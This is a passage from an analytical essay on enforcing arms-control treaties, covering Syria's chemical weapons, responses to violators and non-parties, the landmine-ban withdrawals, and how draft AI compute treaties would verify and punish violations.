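The timing is strong evidence that the threat worked. Syria had built up the stockpile over decades, largely as a counterweight to Israel, and had shown no interest in giving it up until it expected to be bombed. Russia was trying to prevent an American attack and may have pressed President Assad, who needed its support, to accept. Any such pressure would also have resulted from the threat.

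Assad kept using chemical weapons, however. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found that his forces had dropped chlorine on several towns in 2014 and 2015. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so Syria still had it after the declared stockpile was removed. In April 2017 Syrian forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun, which meant that Syria had either hidden some or made more. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base involved. That November Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

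In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, the last rebel-held town near Damascus, and the rebels agreed to leave the following day. The United States, Britain and France then struck three chemical weapons sites. Reports of chemical attacks became rare afterwards, although Washington alleged another in May 2019. The second round of strikes may have persuaded Assad to stop, but by then he was winning the war and had fewer besieged towns to capture. The strikes left him in control of Douma, which the chlorine attack had helped him gain.

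For years the OPCW said that Syria's declaration was incomplete. It could not search freely for what was missing until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let its inspectors in.

### Comparing the cases

Koch and colleagues also studied Germany after the First World War and North Korea. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army and banned many weapons. Germany met some of the Allies' demands when they threatened to occupy more of its territory, but Britain and France had tired of enforcing the treaty by 1927, and Hitler announced open rearmament in 1935. North Korea froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions played an important part in that decision. North Korea later worked secretly on enriching uranium, left the Non-Proliferation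 Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Sometimes a government decides not to respond. In 2007 Russia tested a version of its Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf think this would normally have violated START, and that the violation could have been militarily significant. The United States chose not to make it a dispute. The two governments agreed to use a red-painted box on the missile's container to distinguish the new type from the old one.

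| Case | Response | What the violator did | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–35 | Inspections and threats of occupation, then concessions | Complied in part under threat, then rearmed | Most Germans never accepted the treaty |
| Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Israeli air strike | Built a larger, secret nuclear programme | Iraq may have wanted a bomb in any case |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–90 | Public accusations, no START until it came down | Admitted the breach and dismantled the radar | Gorbachev wanted better relations; the radar was worth little |
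| SALT II, 1986 | United States dropped the limits | Did not change course | The penalty was small, and enforcement may not have been the aim |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1990–92 | Private protests and a few visits | Denied the programme until Yeltsin confirmed it | The Soviet state collapsed |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Inspections, sanctions, bombing, invasion | Destroyed its germ weapons but obstructed inspectors | Defeat in the Gulf War |
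| North Korea, 1993–2006 | Threat of sanctions, then aid | Froze one programme, started another, tested a bomb | It may never have meant to comply; American policy changed in 2001 |
| RS-24 missile, 2007 | None | Kept the missile; START ran its full term | Russia was replacing ageing missiles |
| Syria, 2013 | Threat of air strikes | Gave up its declared stockpile but not chemical warfare | Russian pressure |
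| INF, 2014–19 | Accusations, then withdrawal | Kept the missile | Russia had considered leaving since 2005 |
| Syria, 2017–18 | Two rounds of air strikes | Attacked again after the first, largely stopped after the second | Assad was winning the war |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Expulsions and sanctions | Denied it; another Novichok poisoning followed in 2020 | The sanctions were slow and had many waivers |
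| New START, 2023–26 | Withheld data and inspections | Did not resume its own | The war in Ukraine; the treaty was about to expire |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Air strikes | No visible rebuilding; kept inspectors out of the bombed sites | The war continues, and hidden sites may exist |

The violators that gave up something substantial either faced a military threat or wanted something the other side was withholding. Sanctions alone did not restore compliance in any of these cases, although several of the sanctions were mild.

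Roberts observed in 2001 that few states had returned to compliance without a change of regime. He cited Russia, which confirmed its germ weapons programme only after the Soviet Union fell. Two later cases fit the pattern. The full truth about Iraq came out only after the invasion of 2003, and inspectors could search Syria freely only after Assad fell. Krasnoyarsk is the main exception, although the leadership had changed in that case too.

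Krasnoyarsk was also a dispute between two states, and Koch and colleagues think that made the treaty easier to enforce. America's allies agreed that the radar was illegal but cared much less about it. Koch and colleagues doubt that the allies, if they had been parties to the treaty, would have kept insisting for more than six years that the radar be dismantled. Roberts noticed a similar problem in larger treaties. In the 1990s, Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. In a treaty as large as the Biological Weapons Convention, most governments will be far from any particular violator and have reasons to stay on good terms with it.

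### The cases that never happened

Any list of violations leaves out governments that considered cheating and decided against it, including any deterred by threats. Koch and colleagues admit that their cases may be a skewed sample for this reason, but they still conclude that deterring a determined violator is difficult and perhaps nearly impossible. Their cases cannot support a conclusion that broad, because all four they chose were violations, where deterrence had already failed.

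Any record made up only of violations will understate deterrence, because it omits governments that complied for fear of punishment. Suppose that 100 governments are tempted to cheat and a credible threat of punishment stops 80 of them. The 20 that go ahead will tend to be the most determined. If punishment then brings four of those back into compliance, a historian who looks only at violations will count four successes in 20 cases and call the policy a failure, although it changed the behaviour of 84 governments.

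Comparing mild and harsh responses can also mislead, because governments usually try protests first and save sanctions and bombing for violators that have ignored them. Harsh measures are therefore tried mainly on the hardest cases and will look less effective than they are, much as intensive care has a higher death rate than a village clinic because its patients are sicker.

The bias can also make threats look more effective than they are, because a state that never wanted a weapon looks the same from outside as one that a threat deterred. Most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have probably never considered making germ weapons, so their good record is weak evidence that they fear punishment.

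### Telling pressure from coincidence

Records of what leaders said in private are the best evidence of why a violator changed course. If pressure worked, the records should show officials discussing the penalty before they decided. If the change was coming anyway, they should show that officials had made the decision, or at least planned it, before the penalty became likely. The Soviet papers on Krasnoyarsk provide some of this evidence. Katayev's 1986 note shows that officials had recognised the violation nearly three years before the government gave in, so the government was not reacting to a new discovery. In their 1987 memo, ministers discussed the American demand for dismantling and what Moscow might get in return. But these papers stop two years before the final decision, so they don't cover the period that matters most for explaining it.

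Gorbachev's government gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1989 but was still hiding its germ weapons programme in 1991. If his reforms had been enough to end violations, both should have stopped. The United States had complained publicly about the radar for years and made a treaty conditional on resolving the issue, while its detailed protests about the germ weapons were private and began only in 1990. This suggests that pressure mattered, but the Soviet army also valued the germ weapons more and could hide them, unlike the radar.

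Evidence also comes from what a violator does when the pressure eases and whether it corrects only what others have noticed. Syria shipped out the chemicals it had declared, then used chlorine, which the agreement had let it keep, and sarin it had not declared. A government that had lost interest in chemical weapons would not have done this, so the 2013 threat probably caused the surrender of the stockpile. The reason attacks became rare after 2018 is much less clear. Assad's military records, if they survived his fall, might show whether his commanders stopped asking for chemical weapons or he began refusing their requests.

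## What can be done about states outside a treaty

Israel has never signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so it would not violate the convention if it began making anthrax weapons. The convention's parties could not suspend the ban in response, and they could take countermeasures only if Israel had broken some other rule of international law. They could still use retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts.

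### The law on non-parties

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented. Under the next three articles, an outsider can consent without joining. It takes on an obligation only if the parties meant to offer one and it accepts in writing. It can acquire a right by staying silent, because states are presumed to want benefits. Once it has accepted an obligation, any change normally requires both its consent and that of the parties.

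A government that did not want to join the BWC could therefore accept the ban by letter. General expressions of support are not enough. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but never ratified it. In a statement to the treaty's members, Israel (2025) said that it shared the treaty's "values, norms and goals". That is too vague to count as accepting the treaty's obligations.

Under the main exception, which Article 38 preserves, a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it has also become custom. This is hard to prove. In a case that the International Court of Justice decided in 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a treaty rule for dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The court required "extensive and virtually uniform" practice, including by the states most affected, and evidence that states followed the rule because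 they thought the law required it. It found that the seabed rule did not qualify. Many lawyers also think that a state can escape a new custom by objecting consistently while the rule is forming, unless the rule is a peremptory norm.

The UN Security Council can also impose duties on states outside a treaty, since all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have laws against private groups making or acquiring biological weapons. It deals much less with a government's own weapons.

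### The eight states outside the BWC

The convention had 189 parties in April 2026, according to UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria had signed without ratifying. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel had neither signed nor ratified. SIPRI counts 190 parties.

Cost is unlikely to be what keeps these states out. UNODA estimates that membership would cost Somalia $21 and Israel, the largest prospective contributor, $11,922. Five of the eight states outside the treaty are poor, and their ministries and parliaments probably have more urgent business. Several small states in a similar position have joined recently, including Tuvalu and Micronesia in 2024 and Comoros and Kiribati in 2025.

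Egypt, Israel and Syria are harder cases, because each has fought at least one of the others. Egypt has long refused to accept further limits on its weapons while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Offering laboratory equipment or legal advice does not address that objection.

The parties' rights against these states depend on which of the BWC's rules bind them from another source.

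| Rule | Does it bind a non-party? |
|---|---|
| No use in war | Yes, as custom; Egypt, Israel and Syria are also parties to the Geneva Protocol |
| No development, production or stockpiling | Disputed as custom; signatories may have a weaker duty |
| No help to terrorists seeking the weapons | Yes, under Resolution 1540 |
| Consultation with the parties, and cooperation with an investigation under Article VI | No, though the Security Council could order cooperation |

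The argument that customary international law bans possession of germ weapons is that nearly every state has renounced them and no government now openly claims a right to them. Even those that the United States accuses deny the charge. But the American lawyer Richard Baxter pointed out in 1970 that a widely accepted treaty can make custom harder to prove. The 189 states in the treaty may avoid germ weapons only because they promised to, so the evidence has to come largely from the eight that made no such promise. Syria, one of the eight, provided evidence against the rule in July 2012, when a foreign ministry spokesman said that its chemical or biological weapons were in storage and for use only against foreign aggression. He later retreated from the remark.

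A ban on possession may therefore be customary law, but a government that based a countermeasure on it would be taking a considerable legal risk. It would have a somewhat better case against Egypt or Syria, which have signed the Biological Weapons Convention but not ratified it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. Building a germ arsenal would breach that duty, though it is uncertain how much force the duty keeps after more than 50 years without ratification.

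Getting an outside state to join a treaty gives the other parties much clearer rights. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes. The other members could then demand declarations and send inspectors, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they restored those rights in July 2026, after the new government had opened undeclared sites where inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspected another 100.

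Treaty drafters can also plan for states that never join. They have tried suspending the rules, loosening them, penalising non-members and making no allowance for non-members.

### The Hague rules and the outsider in a war

The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 adopted rules for land warfare, on matters such as prisoners and the bombardment of towns. Governments were unwilling to fight under rules that did not bind everyone on the battlefield, so the 1899 convention ceased to apply once a non-party joined a war between parties, and the 1907 convention applied only if all the belligerents were parties. An 1899 declaration against projectiles that spread poisonous gas had a similar clause.

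Under these clauses, a small country could release the great powers from their promises to one another. Serbia and Montenegro had not ratified the 1907 convention when the First World War began in 1914, so on a strict reading the convention never applied to that war. The 1899 version, which both had ratified, filled much of the gap.

The participation clauses probably made little difference to how armies fought. The United States had refused to sign the gas declaration, but it entered the war two years after Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. Germany's defenders argued that the declaration covered only projectiles and that this gas had come from cylinders, so they did not need the participation clause.

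Governments later abandoned the design. The 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war bound its parties to one another even when a state outside it was fighting, and the conventions of 1949 kept that rule. At Nuremberg, defendants argued that the 1907 convention did not apply because several belligerents had never joined. The tribunal replied in 1946 that by 1939 the convention's rules had become customary law, which bound states whether or not they had joined.

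### The London Naval Treaty and rising limits

Parties to naval treaties could respond to outsiders in steps, because the treaties limited the size of ships and guns. Japan walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936. That March, Britain, France and the United States signed a treaty without it, limiting new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns.

The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or any other party to the earlier Washington treaty had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. A more general provision, the escalator clause, covered other limits. If a state outside the treaty built or acquired a ship that exceeded them, a party could depart from the treaty as far as it thought its security required. It had to tell the other parties what it planned and why, and consult them on keeping the departure small.

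After Japan refused the 14-inch limit on battleship guns, the United States fitted 16-inch guns to its North Carolina class. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its King George V class because waiting for Japan's answer would have delayed the ships. A party that complies early can therefore be left with the weaker weapon even when the treaty allows it to catch up.

In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. When Japan would not say, they invoked the escalator clause and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 for the time being, and France at 35,000 unless another European power went higher.

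Japan had laid down the *Yamato* the previous November. Because the programme was secret, the Western navies did not know that the ship would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. They based their new limit on a guess, which was much too low.

The clause still had some value, because it let the three parties agree on a single higher limit instead of each abandoning the treaty, and they kept exchanging information about their ships. But it put no evident pressure on Japan, and war ended the arrangement in 1939, before anyone could see whether the new limit would last.

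### The Montreal Protocol and trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters worried that factories would move to countries that stayed out. Article 4 therefore required parties to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties, and later exports to them. The parties extended the import ban to certain products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits.

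A ban on trade with non-members puts more pressure on them as membership grows. Suppose that phasing out CFCs costs a country 30, and that selling the affected goods to the whole world is worth 100. If members make up 20% of the market, staying out costs the country only 20 in lost sales, so it stays out. Once they make up more than 30%, joining is cheaper. Each new member then raises the cost of staying out for the rest. The Montreal Protocol avoided a slow start by entering into force only after states responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

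All UN members are now parties to the Montreal Protocol. This was not due to the trade rules alone. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined only after the parties had agreed to create the fund. Industry had also begun to develop substitutes.

These trade restrictions are not countermeasures, because a state outside the treaty breaks no obligation by making CFCs. A party that has agreed to free trade with that state under another agreement therefore needs an exception in that agreement to impose them. The drafters took advice and expected the environmental exceptions in world trade rules to cover the restrictions, but no government has brought a case to test this.

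The Chemical Weapons Convention copied the idea. Since 2000 it has barred its members from trading with non-parties in listed chemicals with both military and commercial uses. This gave most countries with a chemical industry a reason to join, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out. Losing some chemical imports matters little to a government that thinks its survival may depend on keeping the option of chemical weapons.

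A similar rule would be harder to write for biology. A ban on selling fermenters and growth media to Chad or Haiti would mostly hurt their hospitals and food industries, and would put no pressure on a country that can make its own.

### The landmine ban and Russia's neighbours

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them, but not mines designed for vehicles. Parties promise never to use, make or store the banned mines "under any circumstances", whatever their neighbours do. Some 35 states have stayed out, including Russia, China, India and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

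Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all joined the Mine Ban Treaty between 2003 and 2012, when Russia was already outside it, so Russia's absence does not explain why they left. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) traces their change of mind to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

In March 2025 ministers from Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The treaty requires six months' notice, so the Baltic states had left by the end of December and Poland by late February 2026.

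They were the first states to leave. Poland now plans to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish officials have raised the possibility of selling some to allies. Norway also borders Russia but remains a party, so bordering Russia did not make leaving inevitable.

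Ukraine could not leave the same way. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal. President Zelenskyy signed a decree to leave anyway at the end of June 2025, according to Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian lawmaker quoted in TRT World's *Zelenskyy signs decree to exit Ukraine from anti-landmine treaty*. "We cannot remain tied down in conditions where the enemy has no restrictions," Kostenko said. In July, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended.

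Ukraine could not rely on the ordinary rule on release, because Russia is not a party to this treaty and so could not materially breach it, however many mines it laid. Ukraine's foreign ministry therefore used other arguments. Its spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, said in April 2026 that the decision was "not about reciprocity" but about protecting Ukrainians, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. He cited the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and said that security in the region had fundamentally changed.

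The self-defence argument has some support. In 2011 the International Law Commission proposed that a state defending itself may suspend a treaty that is incompatible with its defence. But the Commission did not mean this to override treaties designed for wartime, and a ban on a battlefield weapon looks like one of those. The exit clause is also strong evidence against Ukraine's position, because its drafters considered withdrawal during a war and decided that the withdrawing party should remain bound.

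A change of circumstances is no easier to establish. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention requires that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms what they still have to do. The International Court of Justice said in 1997 that the argument should succeed only in exceptional cases. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members of an AI treaty might meet the test. Russia's invasion was a greater shock than most, but Ukraine may struggle to show that it was unforeseen, because the treaty Ukraine had joined expressly dealt with war and Russia was a heavily armed neighbour outside it.

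The other parties rejected Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, at a meeting Ukraine did not attend. Their final report affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" (quoted in Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). In Human Rights Watch's *Joint civil society statement on Ukraine’s unlawful suspension of the mine ban* (2025), campaigners warned of a dangerous precedent for other humanitarian treaties. According to the campaigners' annual survey, Ukraine has since used and produced mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped from drones.

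The parties responded mildly, asking Ukraine to "further engage" with the convention and expressing "regret" at the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the passage on the withdrawals was too weak. Few governments wanted to punish a country for how it resisted an invasion. Ukraine had also been in breach before. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) lists it with Greece as having failed to destroy its old stockpile.

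### Whether flexibility keeps a treaty alive

The case for flexibility is that the Ottawa Convention gave governments that feared an attack only two lawful choices, full compliance or withdrawal. Poland might have accepted a right to lay mines along one border during an invasion. By withdrawing, it also ended its duties not to export mines and not to stockpile them in peacetime. The rule against leaving during a war made this worse, because a government that expects an attack has to withdraw while it is still at peace. Ukraine had not done so before it was attacked, and then could not lawfully leave.

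Defenders of a rigid ban can answer that an exception for states bordering a country that has mines and is outside the treaty would have been very broad. Canada, which borders the United States, and Thailand, which borders Myanmar, could both have kept their mines from the beginning. Mines also go on killing after a war, and civilians made up 84% of the recorded casualties in 2025.

A rigid ban may influence even states that never join. The United States stayed out, but Abramson records that it used the banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025, with the Baltic withdrawals about to take effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy allowing wider use. The withdrawals did not necessarily cause the change, since the Trump administration had its own reasons. Responsible Statecraft,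 an American online magazine, argues that one exit encourages another when leaving does little political damage. Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025.

It is too early to say that the landmine ban is failing. Five states left, but the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined in 2025 and 2026, Lebanon during a conflict, which leaves 162 parties. The departures still matter more than the totals suggest, because the states that left were the members with the strongest military reasons to want mines, and a ban achieves little if only states that do not want the weapon observe it.

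Flexibility did the least damage in the London treaty, where one outsider's ships led to a limited increase that the parties had to explain to one another. It was most dangerous in the Hague rules, where any outsider could make all the rules stop applying at once. The London method works only if there is a quantity to adjust and the parties have a fairly good idea of what the outsider has. The BWC meets neither condition, because its limit on germ weapons is zero, so permitting even the smallest arsenal would defeat the treaty's purpose, and a party would usually be responding to a programme it could only suspect.

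A BWC party that feels threatened by a state outside the treaty can still withdraw, and unlike a party to the Ottawa Convention, it can do so during a war. But it would have less reason to withdraw than Russia's neighbours had to leave the Ottawa Convention. They had watched both armies in Ukraine rely on landmines, and no recent war has shown biological weapons to be similarly useful.

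## How draft AI and compute treaties would treat violators

No treaty in force limits the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but neither country accepted any limit.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The two sides had already held a first session in September, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They set the next one for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers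 must do before they release a system.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that promise. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Unlike the BWC, the understanding has no text that a complaint could cite.

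Even a channel for reporting AI incidents raises the question of how to respond to a government that breaks its commitments. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the agenda for the November US-China AI dialogue included which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country failed to report one. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, pointed out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government could miss a deadline because it did not know about the incident, and the other side might mistake its silence for concealment.

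### The limits in the most detailed draft

The most detailed plan for a binding treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders think that artificial superintelligence (ASI) built with present methods would probably wipe out humanity. They define ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building ASI, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

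The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval and have to accept monitoring, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using it, but training another model on that scale would be illegal.

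The draft also controls chips so that inspectors can verify these limits. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners of larger clusters would have to register them and let inspectors see how the chips were being used.

A third set of rules bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or undermine the verification methods. Scher and colleagues allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

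### From an inquiry to Protective Actions

Under the draft's dispute procedure, a member that suspects another of a violation would first ask for an explanation, which the accused government has five days to give. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection, a visit to a site it chooses, for which the BWC has no equivalent.

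If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, order the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attack.

Article XII of the treaty text published with MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows a member to act when it has "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is working towards ASI in violation of the treaty, or "imminently intends to". The action must be necessary and proportionate. It should also be a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Members may not use it as a pretext to seize territory or change a government.

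An attacker must publish a statement naming the activities and assets it has targeted and the conditions under which it will stop. It does not have to publish its evidence, so a dispute like the one over the al-Shifa soil sample could arise again.

The attack must end when the treaty's inspectorate certifies that the activity has stopped, when the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware, or when the attacking state itself decides that the threat has abated. Other members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or to retaliate for it. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise one that was unnecessary or badly aimed. No provision requires the Council's permission beforehand. (The article calls the inspectorate by two different acronyms, so the drafters evidently have some tidying up to do.)

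The standard of proof is lower than for ordinary countermeasures, which are unlawful if the alleged violation never happened. Under *Article XII*, a state could bomb a data centre on credible evidence that turned out to be wrong and still have complied with the treaty, at least according to its members. The next section discusses whether international law would accept that.

In another respect the test is stricter than it looks, because the evidence has to show activity *aimed at* developing or deploying ASI. A government that hid 1,000 chips to simulate nuclear explosions would violate the limit on unmonitored clusters, but nobody could lawfully bomb them under this article. The accuser therefore has to establish what the chips are for, as the accuser of a germ laboratory does under the BWC.

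### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the BWC and six under the INF Treaty. The longer period would give the other members more time to negotiate or prepare. But the victim of a violation would have to observe the limits for another year while the violator ignored them.

Such a member would probably try to suspend the treaty instead. A secret superintelligence project fits the description of a breach that "radically changes the position of every party" much better than a germ weapons plant does, because on the draft's reasoning ASI built anywhere would threaten everyone. But the same reasoning makes releasing the member from its obligations a poor remedy. If superintelligence would probably kill the people who built it along with everyone else, a second project would not offset the first and would add another chance of disaster.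 Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may not see it that way and may weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves. A government that expected to control the ASI it built would find release much more attractive.

### A compute cap and chips with a switch

An earlier draft treaty, published by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, left most of these questions open. It would have set a global compute cap, banning anyone from developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. Members would have committed to prepare and test emergency response plans, protect whistleblowers, open new channels of communication and avoid an arms race. They would also have negotiated to set up an agency to enforce the cap.

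Deferring enforcement makes a treaty easier to sign, but the BWC's parties have never managed to add inspections. Adding them to a compute cap would be easier, since chips are easier to count than bacteria. Until the agency existed, though, a member that suspected a violation could rely on little more than the general law on countermeasures.

Other proposals would build enforcement into the hardware. In a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues discussed chips that would need the consent of several parties before they could be used for a risky training run, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. Treaty members could use the same idea to switch off one another's chips after a violation.

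The effect of shutting down a violator's chips depends largely on who can order the shutdown. Suppose chips stop working unless every member renews their licences each month. Any one member could halt a violator without military force or a council's approval, but it could also shut down an innocent country's hospitals and banks over an unrelated dispute. If a shutdown required all members to agree, the violator could veto it. A majority rule would avoid both problems, though it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting a majority of other governments turn off its data centres.

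Disabling a chip has the advantage of being reversible. A government that acted on a false alarm could restore service and pay for the lost time, but it could not undo an air strike. Joint control would also remove most of the delay between a finding and a response.

But the switch works only on chips that have one, and current chips were not built for this. Scher and colleagues warn that remote checks are at an early stage and that an owner could decline to update a chip's software. A violator's hidden chips would presumably lack a working switch, so these schemes would work better against a country that openly misused its registered data centres than against a secret project.

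### What inspectors could detect

Inspectors have several advantages with chips that they lack in biology. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A country that wants more chips has to buy them or build a factory. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre and notice when some go missing.

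Finding existing chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They reject relying on voluntary declarations alone, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Inspectors who have found a chip must still work out what it is being used for, because the same hardware can train new models and run existing ones. The draft bans some training but allows existing models to be run (inference). Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later reduce the number of visits.

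*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, reached a cautiously hopeful conclusion about large facilities. It identified six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A violator would have to defeat several of these methods at once. But many of the devices did not exist yet or had not faced a determined attempt to fool them. The report also focused on operations using thousands of high-end chips, so its findings provide little reassurance about a few dozen chips in a warehouse.

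A chip's location may also reveal little about who is using it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Renting would also be a problem for treaty inspectors, who might find every chip in a country idle or put to permitted use while its government trained a model on machines abroad. To prevent this, the host country's inspectors would also have to check the data centres' customers.

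None of this prevents an open violation. The draft lets countries keep their data centres, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. Scher and colleagues concede that there might be little time to stop it. They considered dismantling the chips and the factories instead, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but chose the milder plan because it would let people keep using existing AI.

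### The ban on research

The research ban comes closest to repeating the BWC's problem. A new training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics, which inspectors cannot photograph from a satellite or weigh. Seemingly harmless research into making a model cheaper to run may also make it possible to train a more capable one. Inspectors would have to judge the researcher's intent, and Goldblat's doubt that any procedure can verify a hostile intention applies here too.

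Scher and colleagues justify the ban by how fast algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval or monitoring. A single discovery can speed this up. They put the reduction from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at about 7.2 times, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

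They propose to check the ban by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers. This may be practical, because they estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors could keep track of a group that size fairly well, and might notice if 50 of its members stopped publishing and moved to the same town. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons scientists, but those scientists could not easily travel or talk to foreigners, and no inspector had a right to interview them.

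Monitored training runs could also reveal violations. Developers could use only approved methods in these runs, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. But a careful violator would keep its discoveries out of monitored runs, and could test them below 10²² FLOP, where the draft requires no monitoring.

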